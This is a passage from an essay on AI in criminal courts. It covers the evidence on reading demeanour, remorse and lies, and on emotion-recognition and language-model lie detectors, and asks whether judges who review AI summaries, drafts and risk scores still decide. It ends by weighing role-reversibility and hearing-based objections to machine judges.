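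A judge's conclusion that a witness is lying is weak evidence when such conclusions are only 54% accurate. If the judge makes mistakes equally often about liars and truthful people, the likelihood ratio is 54 divided by 46, or about 1.17. That raises the probability of a lie from 50% to 54%, or from 20% to about 23%. By comparison, the doctor's evidence about the bruises had a ratio of 20 before anyone questioned its assumptions.

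Bond and DePaulo also found that when half the statements were lies, people who called a statement a lie were right about 56% of the time. If twelve jurors were each right 54% of the time and all thought the witness was lying, their agreement would raise the probability that the witness was lying from 50% to about 87%, but only if their judgements were independent. They are not, since all twelve watch the same witness and probably share the same beliefs about how liars behave.

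Trials differ from these experiments, which mostly involved brief encounters with strangers and no chance to check the facts. Judges may see a witness for hours. Familiarity may help a little: in experiments that tested it, people who had seen the speaker before judged correctly 56% of the time, compared with 52% for people who had not. Bond and DePaulo add that the ability to detect lies is a larger effect than many well-known ones in social psychology. That is a fair defence of it as a research finding, but it does not make the ability reliable enough for a court deciding whether to imprison someone.

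Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, considered two explanations for the poor results. People may look for the wrong signs, or liars may give few signs that anyone could use. The second problem would also limit machines, because a program can learn to ignore eye contact but can't detect signs that liars don't give. Much of the evidence supports this second explanation. DePaulo and colleagues (2003) examined 158 possible signs of lying and found that most had no connection with lying and the rest were generally weak.

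### Twenty-three judges on remorse

Remorse is harder to study than lying because researchers cannot easily find out who really feels it. For *So You're Sorry?* (2014), Zhong, Baranoski and colleagues interviewed 23 criminal court judges in Connecticut about how they recognise remorse. Some took eye contact as a sign of it, while others took a lack of eye contact as one. One judge claimed to be "pretty good at picking out the fakers", but another called it "the height of arrogance" to think a judge could tell from the bench.

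The researchers found many of these judges through recommendations from other judges, so the sample can't show how common each opinion is. But it does show that judges may disagree about whether a defendant who looks at the floor seems sorry or indifferent. The American Judges Association's *Remorse & Judging* (2020) reproduces a summary by Susan Bandes, who finds that judges' readings of demeanour rest on unstated rules about what counts as remorse. Because the rules are unstated, defendants can't easily follow them or appeal against them.

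Kate Rossmanith's research with 20 judges and magistrates in New South Wales found similar confidence, though many also wanted evidence of remorse from outside the courtroom. Their caution seems wise. *Sincerity Is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a video of an actor apologising for a crime, which researchers chose because earlier viewers had disagreed widely about how sincere he seemed. Those viewers had all watched the same performance, so their disagreement must have come from differences between them.

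These impressions can affect sentences. In *Effective connectivity and criminal sentencing decisions*, laypeople and legal experts considered five fictional murder cases, and every participant reduced the punishment for a remorseful defendant and increased it for a remorseless one. The Connecticut judges had agreed that remorse makes no difference in crimes as serious as murder. They may have underestimated how much it influences them, or judges may have less discretion in real murder cases. Greberman and Berryessa (2025) note that emotion's effects on the outcomes of real cases often vary.

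Looking for remorse also encourages people to perform it. *Professional regulation and attitudinal issues* describes how doctors facing disciplinary tribunals can prepare a "redemption script", but must avoid sounding as if they are following one. In *Motala v GMC*, a doctor unintentionally gave the impression that he was treating insight as a box-ticking exercise, which cast doubt on his sincerity. A defendant can now get a polished apology from a chatbot in seconds, so good wording is probably weaker evidence of remorse than it once was, but judges who rely on delivery instead will favour good actors.

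### Trauma and culture

Suppose Price describes his fall in a flat voice and smiles once. A judge who expects victims to look upset may doubt him, although some people go numb or smile when they are nervous. Leonetti (2023) describes how the same expectation harms suspects in *The Myth of the Appropriate Response to Trauma*. Police and courts assume that there is a normal way to react to tragedy, that people who react differently are guilty, and that officials can tell the difference. She argues that psychological research contradicts these assumptions and that they have contributed to wrongful convictions.

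Cultural differences make the problem worse. Lowering one's eyes before a judge can show respect in one community and look evasive in another. Everett and Nienstedt found that race and ethnicity affected how people evaluated expressions of remorse. Even judges with years of experience may not correct for this, because nobody tells them which defendants were really sorry.

### Software that labels faces and voices

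Emotion-recognition software promises a more consistent reading. A typical system for faces works in four steps:

1. It finds the face in each frame of a video and marks points such as the corners of the mouth.
2. It converts those points, or the image itself, into numbers. Some systems use the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers visible movements: 4 for lowering the brows, 12 for pulling up the corners of the lips.
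3. It compares these numbers with patterns learned from many images that people have already labelled "angry", "sad" and so on.
4. It gives each label a score, such as 70% for sadness and 20% for fear.

Some AI systems infer emotion from faces, and others from the pitch, loudness and pace of voices. The labels used to train them usually record what an observer thought the person felt or what an actor was trying to express. A system that matched these labels perfectly would predict how people describe a face or voice, but it could still be wrong about what the person felt.

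Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, describe a Microsoft product that scored faces for anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and a neutral state, but not remorse. The nearest label for a remorseful Cole would probably be sadness, which he might also feel at the thought of prison.

Barrett and colleagues argue that a face is a poor guide to feelings, although they accept that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. An emotion does not reliably produce the same expression each time, and a given expression can accompany different emotions or none, so someone who scowls may only be concentrating. Researchers have also not adequately accounted for context and culture.

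*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* cites an analysis of 76 studies in which people showed the expected expression in about 22% of emotional episodes. Suppose that figure holds for sadness, and that people also make a sad face in 10% of the moments when they are not sad, a number invented for this example. A sad face then has a likelihood ratio of 2.2 (22 divided by 10), which is modest evidence of sadness. The absence of a sad face has a ratio of about 0.87 (78 divided by 90), so it barely counts against sadness. On these figures, a judge who infers from Cole's blank expression that he feels nothing is relying on almost no evidence.

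Some psychologists reply that each basic emotion has a core expression, which people hide or modify to suit the occasion. Even if they are right, a defendant's face is still hard to read if he is hiding what he feels. Software that also considered the situation might do better than the systems Barrett and colleagues reviewed in 2019. That would be closer to how Solomon reasoned about people's reactions to a particular event.

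The criticism applies to judges as well as software. Barrett and colleagues quote Justice Anthony Kennedy in *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992) on the need to "know the heart and mind of the offender". Nevada had forced Riggins, a murder defendant, to take antipsychotic drugs during his trial, and Kennedy worried that the drugs would change his demeanour. Jurors could have mistaken a side effect for a lack of remorse. Software analysing video of him could have made the same error unless someone had entered information about the drugs.

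### Language models as lie detectors

Language models have been about as poor as people at detecting lies. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave four models 700 statements, half of them lies. The statements included hotel reviews, opinions about friends, interviews with students who denied cheating, and transcripts from real trials. Each model judged every statement under seven theories of deception, with and without passages from the academic literature, which produced 39,200 judgements. The models were right 54.6% of the time, and adding the passages made no significant difference.

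The choice of theory had only a small effect on accuracy, which ranged from 51% to 59%, but a large effect on how often the models judged statements truthful. Models that used the theory that honest people offer details somebody could check judged only 32% of the statements truthful. Models that used the theory that people are mostly honest judged 88% truthful. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for judging statements when they lacked useful information. If Cole's judge used such a tool, whoever wrote its instructions could largely determine whether it rated the neighbour as truthful.

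Levine devised the theory that people are mostly honest, but he took no part in building the tools or calculating the results. A more serious limitation is that the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were not the strongest available by late 2026. Newer models may do better, but not necessarily much better if the statements contain few signs of lying. All 39,200 judgements also concern the same 700 statements.

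Markowitz and Levine also summarise a 2025 study in which Miah and colleagues reported nearly 80% accuracy at detecting lies in material from real trials. For trials that ended in a conviction, however, the collection's creators took lies from the defendant and truthful statements from other witnesses, so a model could score well by working out who was speaking. Relying on convictions to identify liars also means that a wrongly convicted defendant would count as a liar.

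Adding sound and video did not remove the bias. In their own 2025 study, Markowitz and Levine found that Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to classify people talking about their friends as honest and students being questioned about cheating as lying. Prompting it to act as an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference to its accuracy. A tool that is more likely to classify people as lying when they are being questioned would be a bad choice for a criminal court, where witnesses give much of their evidence under questioning.

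### Tests of emotional understanding

Models do much better when the test describes the situation for them. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. A question might describe a man whose colleague has taken credit for his idea, and the test-taker has to say what the man probably feels or should do next. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies.

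The published tests may have appeared in the models' training data, in which case 81% would overstate their ability. Still, the result suggests that models have much of the general knowledge Solomon used. They can often say what a mother would feel if a king threatened her child. But the test question, like the written cases that researchers gave to judges and models, settles the facts in advance, and nobody in it is exaggerating his distress. A model could therefore score 81% on written situations and about 55% at detecting lies.

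### Naming an emotion and deciding what it counts for

Suppose the court convicts Cole. Before sentencing he says, with a shaking voice, "I'm sorry Price got hurt," and a perfect emotion detector reports sadness and shame. The judge would still need to know what Cole is ashamed of. Zhong and colleagues began their interviews by defining remorse as distress that comes from accepting personal responsibility for harming someone. Cole could be very sad about Price's injuries and still believe he acted in self-defence.

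The judge then has to decide whether this should affect the sentence. Some of the Connecticut judges thought a lack of remorse made a defendant more dangerous and justified a harsher punishment. Others thought it should never add to a sentence, because defendants have a right to maintain their innocence and can't be expected to regret a crime they deny. So two judges could both accept the detector's report about Cole and still impose different sentences.

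Part of their disagreement is about facts. Many of the judges treated remorse as a sign that a defendant was less likely to offend again, but Zhong and colleagues cite legal scholars who found no empirical evidence for this. Researchers could test whether remorse predicts reoffending, and software might help them. But no study of reoffending can settle whether a man who insists he is innocent should serve longer than one who apologises.

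### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover a defendant in court, although it would presumably stop a court from monitoring its employees' emotions. Outside the banned settings, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, along with lie detectors used by the police. The Act would therefore allow a court to use software that scores Cole's face, subject to the duties for high-risk systems, which have been postponed. Other laws might still forbid it.

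This line is hard to defend. The Act's introductory text criticises emotion recognition for limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three faults Barrett and colleagues identified. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education as a reason for the ban. But Cole has less power over his judge than most employees have over their managers, and unlike them, he can't leave.

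The definition of emotion recognition is also narrow, covering only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Software that analyses a video of Cole's apology falls within it, but a chatbot that reads a transcript of the same apology generally does not. That chatbot could still fall within the Act's separate category for tools that help judges interpret facts. The distinction makes sense if the main concern is intrusive monitoring of people's bodies, but less sense if it is courts relying on bad guesses about sincerity.

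### A better reader, or less weight?

A machine could easily detect lies better than people do and still be too inaccurate to use. If people are right only about 54% of the time, slightly better than chance, then Winter's suggestion that AI needs only to be better than human judges sets a low standard. Suppose 20 of every 100 witnesses lie, and a program correctly classifies 70% of liars and 70% of truthful witnesses. It would flag 14 liars and 24 truthful witnesses, so nearly two thirds of those it flagged would be honest. A judge with 54% accuracy would do even worse, which is a good reason for the judge to be less confident.

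Programs have an advantage over judges in that researchers can measure a program's error rate before a court adopts it, while a judge's error rate is usually unknown. But a biased program could affect cases in every court that buys it, rather than in a single judge's courtroom. Witnesses could also practise in front of the same software until it rated them as sincere.

It seems better to give demeanour less weight, whether a person or a machine reads it. American courts have often done the reverse. Model jury instructions quoted by Bond and DePaulo tell jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand". In an interview with Wisconsin Public Radio, Bandes proposed telling jurors that facial expressions are not a window into the soul. But she doubts that a complete ban would work for remorse. *Remorse, Demeanor, and the Consequences of Misinterpretation* argues that people's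 views of remorse and blame are so closely tied that it may be impossible to stop them considering remorse.

Courts can look for better evidence. Bond and DePaulo found that unprepared lies are somewhat easier to detect than prepared ones, which is a reason to ask witnesses unexpected questions, preferably ones whose answers can be checked. To assess remorse, several Connecticut judges looked at whether the defendant had repaid the victim, sought treatment or obeyed court orders. Such evidence can favor rich defendants, who can repay money more easily than poor ones, but a lawyer can challenge it more easily than a judge's impression of a face.

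Relying less on demeanour would weaken Roberts's example of why courts need human judges, because a language model can also read a transcript or a record of payments. But a judge who notices the neighbour's long pause before "Cole, I think" can still use it by asking her why she hesitated. If she says she was trying to remember which man wore the grey coat, the judge can ask the police officer what each man was wearing.

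## Does a judge who reviews AI output still decide?

Cole's judge can ask the neighbour why she hesitated only if the judge knows about the pause. At a trial she would hear it herself, but if she works from an AI summary or draft, she may never learn of it. Her signature on the judgment is then weak evidence of who decided the case. A decision is machine-assisted if a person makes it after using a tool's output, and machine-made if the tool settles its content, even if a person signs it. Many rules on AI in courts require a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the output before it takes effect. A judge meets that requirement whether she reads the whole file or signs without reading any of it.

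### A phrase from the debate about weapons

Lawyers who want something stricter often ask for "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

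Opponents of these weapons worried that a machine might mistake civilians for fighters. If it did, there might be nobody to hold responsible, because the commander, the manufacturer and the programmers could each say that they hadn't chosen the target. Some also thought it wrong in principle for a machine to decide who dies, however accurate it became. People with any of these worries could support a call for meaningful human control, partly because nobody had defined the term. Liu and Xu report that it still has no universally accepted definition, and that the United States has criticised the idea as subjective and ambiguous.

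In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a definition of such control, starting from the observation that having a human in the loop is not enough. An operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has too little information to control anything. Another operator may have plenty of information and still misjudge what the machine can do.

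Their account borrows from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help and be unable to go out, so his behaviour doesn't respond to a reason that he fully accepts. Someone acting after brainwashing may respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to people who act through machines, and set two conditions:

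- Tracking: the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that those reasons depend on. If the reasons or facts had been different, its behaviour would have been different too.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

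A system can get good results without tracking the right things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow. A record of correct answers would not have revealed the problem, so somebody had to ask what the program would do with a slightly different picture.

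Tracing can link responsibility for an outcome to an earlier choice or to another person. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. If someone else secretly drugged his tea, that person is responsible. Meaningful control does not guarantee a good outcome, since a commander can have it while knowingly using a weapon for an unlawful attack.

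### A summary, a draft and a score

Suppose Cole's judge reads only a summary, which reports that the neighbour saw Cole move first. The summary might well have been the same if the neighbour had said "Cole, definitely" instead of "Cole, I think". If so, her decision can't reflect the neighbour's doubt, and tracking fails for that piece of evidence, even if it holds for the photographs. Reading the transcript would fix this. Tracing is less of a problem, because a judge can easily know that summaries leave out expressions of doubt and that Cole will hold her responsible. A judge who knows this and still reads only the summary is in roughly the same position as the drunk driver.

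Now suppose that she receives a complete draft judgment that rejects self-defence, and signs it. Whether she decided the case depends on what she would have done if the tool had drafted an acquittal from the same file. If she would have signed that too, her review added nothing and the tool determined the outcome. If she would have stopped because the neighbour's evidence seemed too strong for an acquittal, she was deciding. An appeal court can't tell which happened, because the signed judgment reads the same either way.

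A credibility score is the hardest output to defend. Suppose that software analyses the neighbour's voice and rates her 71% credible. A sore throat may affect the score, much as snow affected the wolf program's output. The judge can check a summary against the transcript but has no document to check the score against. Tracing may also fail, in a way that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe for weapons. In their case, the programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commander answers for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the machine. If the same is true of the software company and the judge, nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

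The two conditions are too weak for courts in one respect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers or legislators instead of the person operating it, and the tracing condition requires only one suitable person somewhere in the chain. If a drafting tool responded properly to every legal consideration, and a court official understood it thoroughly and accepted the blame for its mistakes, judges could sign its drafts unread and the system might still be under meaningful human control. But Cole was tried before a particular judge, whom the prosecution had to persuade. The outcome of a case ought to depend on the reasons of the judge hearing it and trace back to her. She counts as deciding if, had the evidence differed in a way that mattered, she would have noticed and therefore reached a different result. This test is demanding, and a judge who uses no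 software may still fail it by relying on a clerk's memo.

### Lessons from missiles and surgery

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, compare human control of machines in courts, weapons and robotic surgery. They give the person in control the same three jobs in each setting: to stop the machine's errors from doing harm, to ensure that somebody is accountable, and to see that decisions about people's rights come from a moral agent. How much control this takes depends on the task and on where and how the system works.

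Two machines can have the same formal level of autonomy and still need different amounts of supervision. A surgeon supervises both ROBODOC, which cuts bone according to a plan made before the operation, and STAR, an experimental robot that has stitched the intestines of pigs. Bone is rigid, but intestines move with breathing and blood flow, so STAR's supervisor has to watch much more closely. Evidence also differs in how much it can change. The dates of Cole's messages will stay the same whatever else turns up, but the meaning of "you'll be sorry" can change when somebody finds another message. A program might report both the dates and the meaning under the same rule about human approval, but the judge would need to review the meaning much more closely.

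Amoroso and Tamburrini propose four levels for courts:

- Level 0: a person does the work with support from a program.
- Level 1: the program recommends a course of action and a person decides whether to approve it, but must justify any departure.
- Level 2: the program issues a binding decision, which a person checks only if a party asks.
- Level 3: the program's decision is binding and final.

They would require level 0, or at most level 1, for decisions about personal freedom or family relationships. They would allow level 3 only for rights people are free to give up, and only with the informed consent of everyone concerned.

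Their scheme is a sensible start, but some of the details are doubtful. They treat the admissibility of evidence as a routine matter suited to levels 1 and 2, although deciding whether jurors may see photographs of Price's bruises means weighing probative value against prejudice. They also set a stricter standard for weapons than for court decisions that can send someone to prison. Their default for weapons is that a person selects the target or chooses among several that a program suggests, so approving a single target selected by the program isn't enough. At level 1 in court, however, the judge approves a single recommendation. She has to write reasons only if she disagrees, which makes agreeing quicker.

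The comparison has limits. A judge usually has more time than a surgeon or someone supervising a missile defence system, who may have only seconds to react, so courts have less excuse for hasty review. But a surgeon who approves a bad plan may see the bleeding within minutes, while a judge may never learn that she was wrong. Judges therefore have fewer chances to get better at reviewing AI output.

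### Judges who receive risk scores

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, is the usual reason to doubt that a reviewing judge really decides. American criminal courts offer some evidence, because many of them give judges risk scores. These scores typically estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime, based on facts such as his age, pending charges and criminal record. Most of the programs that produce them are far simpler than a language model, but researchers have studied their effect on real decisions.

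*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that risk scores influenced sentencing, leading judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But judges also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), which reviews the research on risk scores, adds that the recommendations lost influence over time and that judges' departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. The judges in the 2024 study were plainly still deciding, which offers some reassurance to people who fear automation bias, but their independence did not obviously improve the decisions.

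A recommendation can affect judges even when it gives them no new information. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, Kentucky has used a formula since 1976 to assess defendants' risk. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not set money bail for defendants who scored below a cut-off. The economist Albright used this change as a natural experiment, comparing decisions above and below the cut-off, before and after the change. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%.

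Albright explains this with a model in which judges consider the consequences of a mistake as well as its likelihood. If a judge releases somebody who then commits a crime, she can point out that she followed the official recommendation. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Following a recommendation to avoid blame would be a different problem from automation bias, because a judge could do it even after checking the recommendation carefully. It would also weaken tracing, since the recommendation allows her to feel less responsible for what happens. But if judges had been setting bail for low-risk people mainly to avoid blame, protection from blame may have improved their decisions.

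Imai and co-authors ran the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court, with 1,891 cases. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who received recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who received none. The 70% figure doesn't measure how much the judges relied on the program, because they would have made many of the same decisions without it.

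Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is no sign of over-reliance so far and that the tools have had modest effects at most. That seems right for risk scores, but it may not apply to summaries and drafts. A judge can ignore a risk score without doing any extra work, but if she ignores a summary she has to read the transcript, and if she rejects a draft she has to write the judgment herself. Judges who readily disregard risk scores may therefore be much less willing to disregard summaries and drafts.

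Judges also differ in how well they use the power to override. In a sample of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they picked out useful facts that it did not have, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, and were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, which were not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

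### Checking debt cases in Los Angeles

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on reviewing default judgments, which the Los Angeles court already does badly. A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant because the defendant never responded, and only 6% of people facing debt claims in that court respond. Court lawyers spend an average of four minutes checking each file, which has about 55 pages, against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 claims that the court had granted. The court should have refused 4% and reduced the amount in 10%, and 32% contained errors that the claimant should have corrected first.

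The tool, built on GPT-4.1, assesses the requirements one at a time. It retrieves the pages that seem relevant and copies passages from them. Software then searches the original file for each passage and discards any it can't find. The model uses only the remaining passages to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and gives an explanation with links to the quotations. The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and gave them twelve cases each, with or without the tool.

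| | Average accuracy over seven requirements |
|---|---|
| Students without the tool | 88% |
| Tool alone | 93% |
| Students with the tool | 94% |

Students with the tool were also about 26% faster. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. The experiment is good evidence that people can check cited recommendations without simply obeying them. It's weaker evidence that their checking adds much, because students with the tool were only about one percentage point more accurate than the tool alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. They were slightly less accurate than the tool at judging whether the amount requested matched the original complaint.

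The most serious defects were too rare to show whether the tool helped students catch them. Each group did eleven reviews of cases that the court should have refused outright. Students with the tool rejected nine, and students without it rejected eight. Both groups missed half of the defects in the suing company's evidence that it owned the debt, which takes more reasoning to assess than looking up a date. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, which the court's own staff do not get.

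Most of these tasks involved finding and comparing facts. The tool did not draft judgments, and nobody had to decide whether a witness was telling the truth. A student can check a payment date against a quoted line in seconds, but Cole's judge could not learn why the neighbour paused by reading a quotation from her testimony.

### How review can add errors

An invented example shows why careful review may still leave a court worse off. A program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer reads them all and overturns 34, including 15 that were wrong and 19 that were right. Her review removes 15 errors and adds 19, so the court ends up with 54, four more than if she had approved every recommendation without reading it.

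The reviewer caught 15 of the program's 50 errors (30%) but wrongly overturned 19 of its 950 correct recommendations (only 2%), so her review added four errors overall. To reduce errors, she would have to overturn fewer than 15 correct recommendations, or less than about 1.6%. Whether a reviewer with her two rates helps depends on how good the program is, as the table shows.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors she catches | Correct ones she overturns | Errors left |
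|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 10 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

As an AI program improves, a judge who reviews its output has to get better at telling its errors from its correct answers just to avoid making the results worse. This may also become harder, because people find it difficult to stay alert for errors that seldom happen.

The calculation gives every error equal weight, but courts consider some errors worse than others. If the 15 errors she caught would have sent innocent people to prison, and the 19 she introduced each let a guilty person off a small fine, her review was well worth having. The parties may also value having a person consider their case, even if she doesn't make the decision more accurate. But a court that justifies review as a safeguard against mistakes should find out whether it removes more mistakes than it adds.

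We can't tell from the overall approval rate whether a judge is still deciding, because a high rate can mean that the reviewer is lazy or that the program is good. Our reviewer approved 966 of 1,000 recommendations, and a perfect reviewer would have approved 950.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies usually fail because people can't perform the oversight they require. He also argued that the policies do harm by giving false reassurance. An agency can answer complaints about a bad program by pointing to the official who approves its output, and that official can take the blame when something goes wrong.

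Green's own research supports part of this. In an experiment he published with Yiling Chen in 2019, people who received an algorithm's risk predictions made better predictions than people who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report. The frequent overrides in the risk-score studies don't refute Green's argument that oversight fails to correct errors. They show that those judges did not simply approve the program's output, but the randomised trial found no improvement in accuracy.

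Green would require an agency, before adopting a program, to justify in writing why it is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could review the justification before the agency went ahead. A court that wanted a drafting tool like the American Arbitration Association's would have to show how often judges correct wrong drafts, whereas at present it might show only that they have the power to correct them.

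The Los Angeles experiment suggests that Green is too pessimistic about some tasks, since the students caught most of the tool's mistakes. It is also the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. His proposal is harder to apply to the meaning of Cole's message or the neighbour's credibility, because researchers have no known correct answers to test against. It implies that a court should not use a tool for those questions. Courts have no such evidence about judges either, as the tool's defenders could reply, but the law already requires a judge and does not require the tool.

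### Making review work better

A judge could record her own view before she sees the tool's. With a draft judgment this takes little extra work, because she has to read the file anyway and needs to write only a paragraph on whom she believes and why. If the draft reaches a different conclusion, she will at least notice. With a summary it takes much more work, because she has to read the documents first. People also become attached to what they have written down, so she might reject more of the tool's errors but also more of its good corrections. Judges in Shenzhen already decide first, and they would test their decisions better by asking the model for the best case against their view instead of the best case for it.

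There is better evidence for showing the source passages. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which explanations that helped people verify an answer reduced over-reliance, while free-form explanations of how an AI system reached its answer increased it. They also cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting in the text cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Courts could therefore get much of the benefit from a tool that marks passages in the neighbour's transcript and leaves the judge to read them. However, a reader in a hurry may skip whatever the tool didn't mark.

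Requiring written reasons only for disagreement, as at Amoroso and Tamburrini's level 1, probably encourages agreement. In the invented example, this requirement might have stopped some of the 19 bad overrides, but it would also have discouraged some of the 15 good ones. Requiring reasons for agreement too would remove the imbalance, except that a judge could paste in the tool's explanation. A better rule might require her to identify the strongest evidence against the recommendation and explain in a sentence or two why it did not change her mind, which would be hard to do without opening the file.

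None of this will help much if reviewers have no time. The senior English judge Sir Geoffrey Vos has worried about people approving machine decisions in bulk, but people can also approve claims in bulk without a machine, as the Los Angeles court shows. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had refused none on the grounds that Worledge and colleagues audited, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The researchers' assistants took about 14 minutes to check a case properly. At that rate, checking the 30,000 requests that the court may send for manual review in a year would take about 7,000 hours instead of the present 2,000. The extra 5,000 hours would occupy roughly three full-time lawyers, if each works 1,700 hours a year. Adding that much staff time seems cheap for the largest trial court in the country and would be reasonable to try alongside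 any software.

A tool could also make the time pressure worse. The students who used it saved about 13 seconds per requirement, or a minute and a half over the seven. An administrator might then give each reviewer more cases, which could take up the time they had for catching the tool's mistakes. Tracing is useful here because it can extend responsibility to the administrator. Someone who schedules four minutes for 55 pages shares responsibility for what the reviewer misses.

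Auditing overrides would have exposed the problem in the invented example, because an experienced judge who re-examined the 34 overrides would have found that 19 were mistakes. But she would have learned nothing about the 35 errors that the reviewer missed, which are among the 966 approvals. To find those, she would also have to check a random sample of approvals, and a sample of 100 would contain only three or four. Courts could also copy airport security, where software sometimes inserts a fake image of a weapon into an X-ray scan to see if the inspector notices. They would have to plant false recommendations in closed or invented cases, so that no real party suffered if a reviewer missed one.

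An audit needs someone who can say what the right answer was. In Los Angeles, three assistants checked each file against detailed guidelines, and the majority view counted as correct. That works well for payment dates. But if three experienced judges listened to a recording of the neighbour's testimony and disagreed about her pause, a majority vote would not show that the reviewer had made a mistake.

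## Would an accurate machine judge still wrong the people it judges?

Suppose a program could find facts and apply the law as accurately as Cole's judge, even when interpreting the neighbour's pause, where nobody yet knows how to measure accuracy. Cole might still object to it, because people can have good complaints about correct decisions. If a judge refused to let him speak and convicted him on the file alone, she would wrong him even if he had attacked Price. But that example shows only that Cole's side deserves proper consideration, which a program might also give it, so opponents of machine judges need a further reason why the judge has to be a person.

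### Changing places with the accused

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy the people who judge should be exposed to the same kind of judgment themselves, which they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts Cole of assault lives under the same law and could be arrested under it herself. She has a "there but for the grace of god" reason to take care, and her verdict is part of how citizens govern themselves. A program, however accurate, will never be put on trial. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude, partly as a joke, that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants.

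A follow-up paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), says that this reason would still hold even if machines produced demonstrably better results. If so, an accurate machine could still wrong Cole.

Role-reversibility describes juries better than some other courts. A judge who decides deportation cases is usually a citizen and so cannot be deported. If judge and judged always had to be able to change places, deportation hearings would already wrong the people in them. Some critics of immigration courts might accept that, but it is a sweeping conclusion to accept in order to reject software. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that only certain judgments need to be reversible, and their main example is the criminal jury trial.

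Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves, and that a system of AI judges might achieve the same things in other ways. For example, a judge who could face the same power has a reason not to abuse it, but a program with no interests of its own may not need that restraint. The objection is weaker for self-government. Voters could replace the legislators who chose the program, but voting is a poor substitute for taking part in a verdict as a juror.

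Henderson and Brennan-Marquez also argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible, even in principle, to automate. Suppose Cole deserves fourteen months and the judge gives him ten because his father is dying. If programmers wrote a rule that shortened sentences for defendants with dying parents, Cole would be entitled to the reduction, and it would no longer be mercy. This is a good argument against leniency by formula, but a language model needs no such rule and could shorten a sentence for a reason nobody had listed in advance. To deny that this is mercy, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would probably have to say that only someone who might need mercy can give it. They may be right about the word, but Cole's sentence would be the same length whether or not we call the reduction mercy.

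### A hearing before someone who can be moved

Another argument is about why hearings matter. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes two legal theorists on this. Lon Fuller thought adjudication is distinctive because the parties take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments, so anything that makes their participation meaningless destroys the adjudication. Jeremy Waldron thinks hearings treat people with respect, "as though they had a view or perspective of their own".

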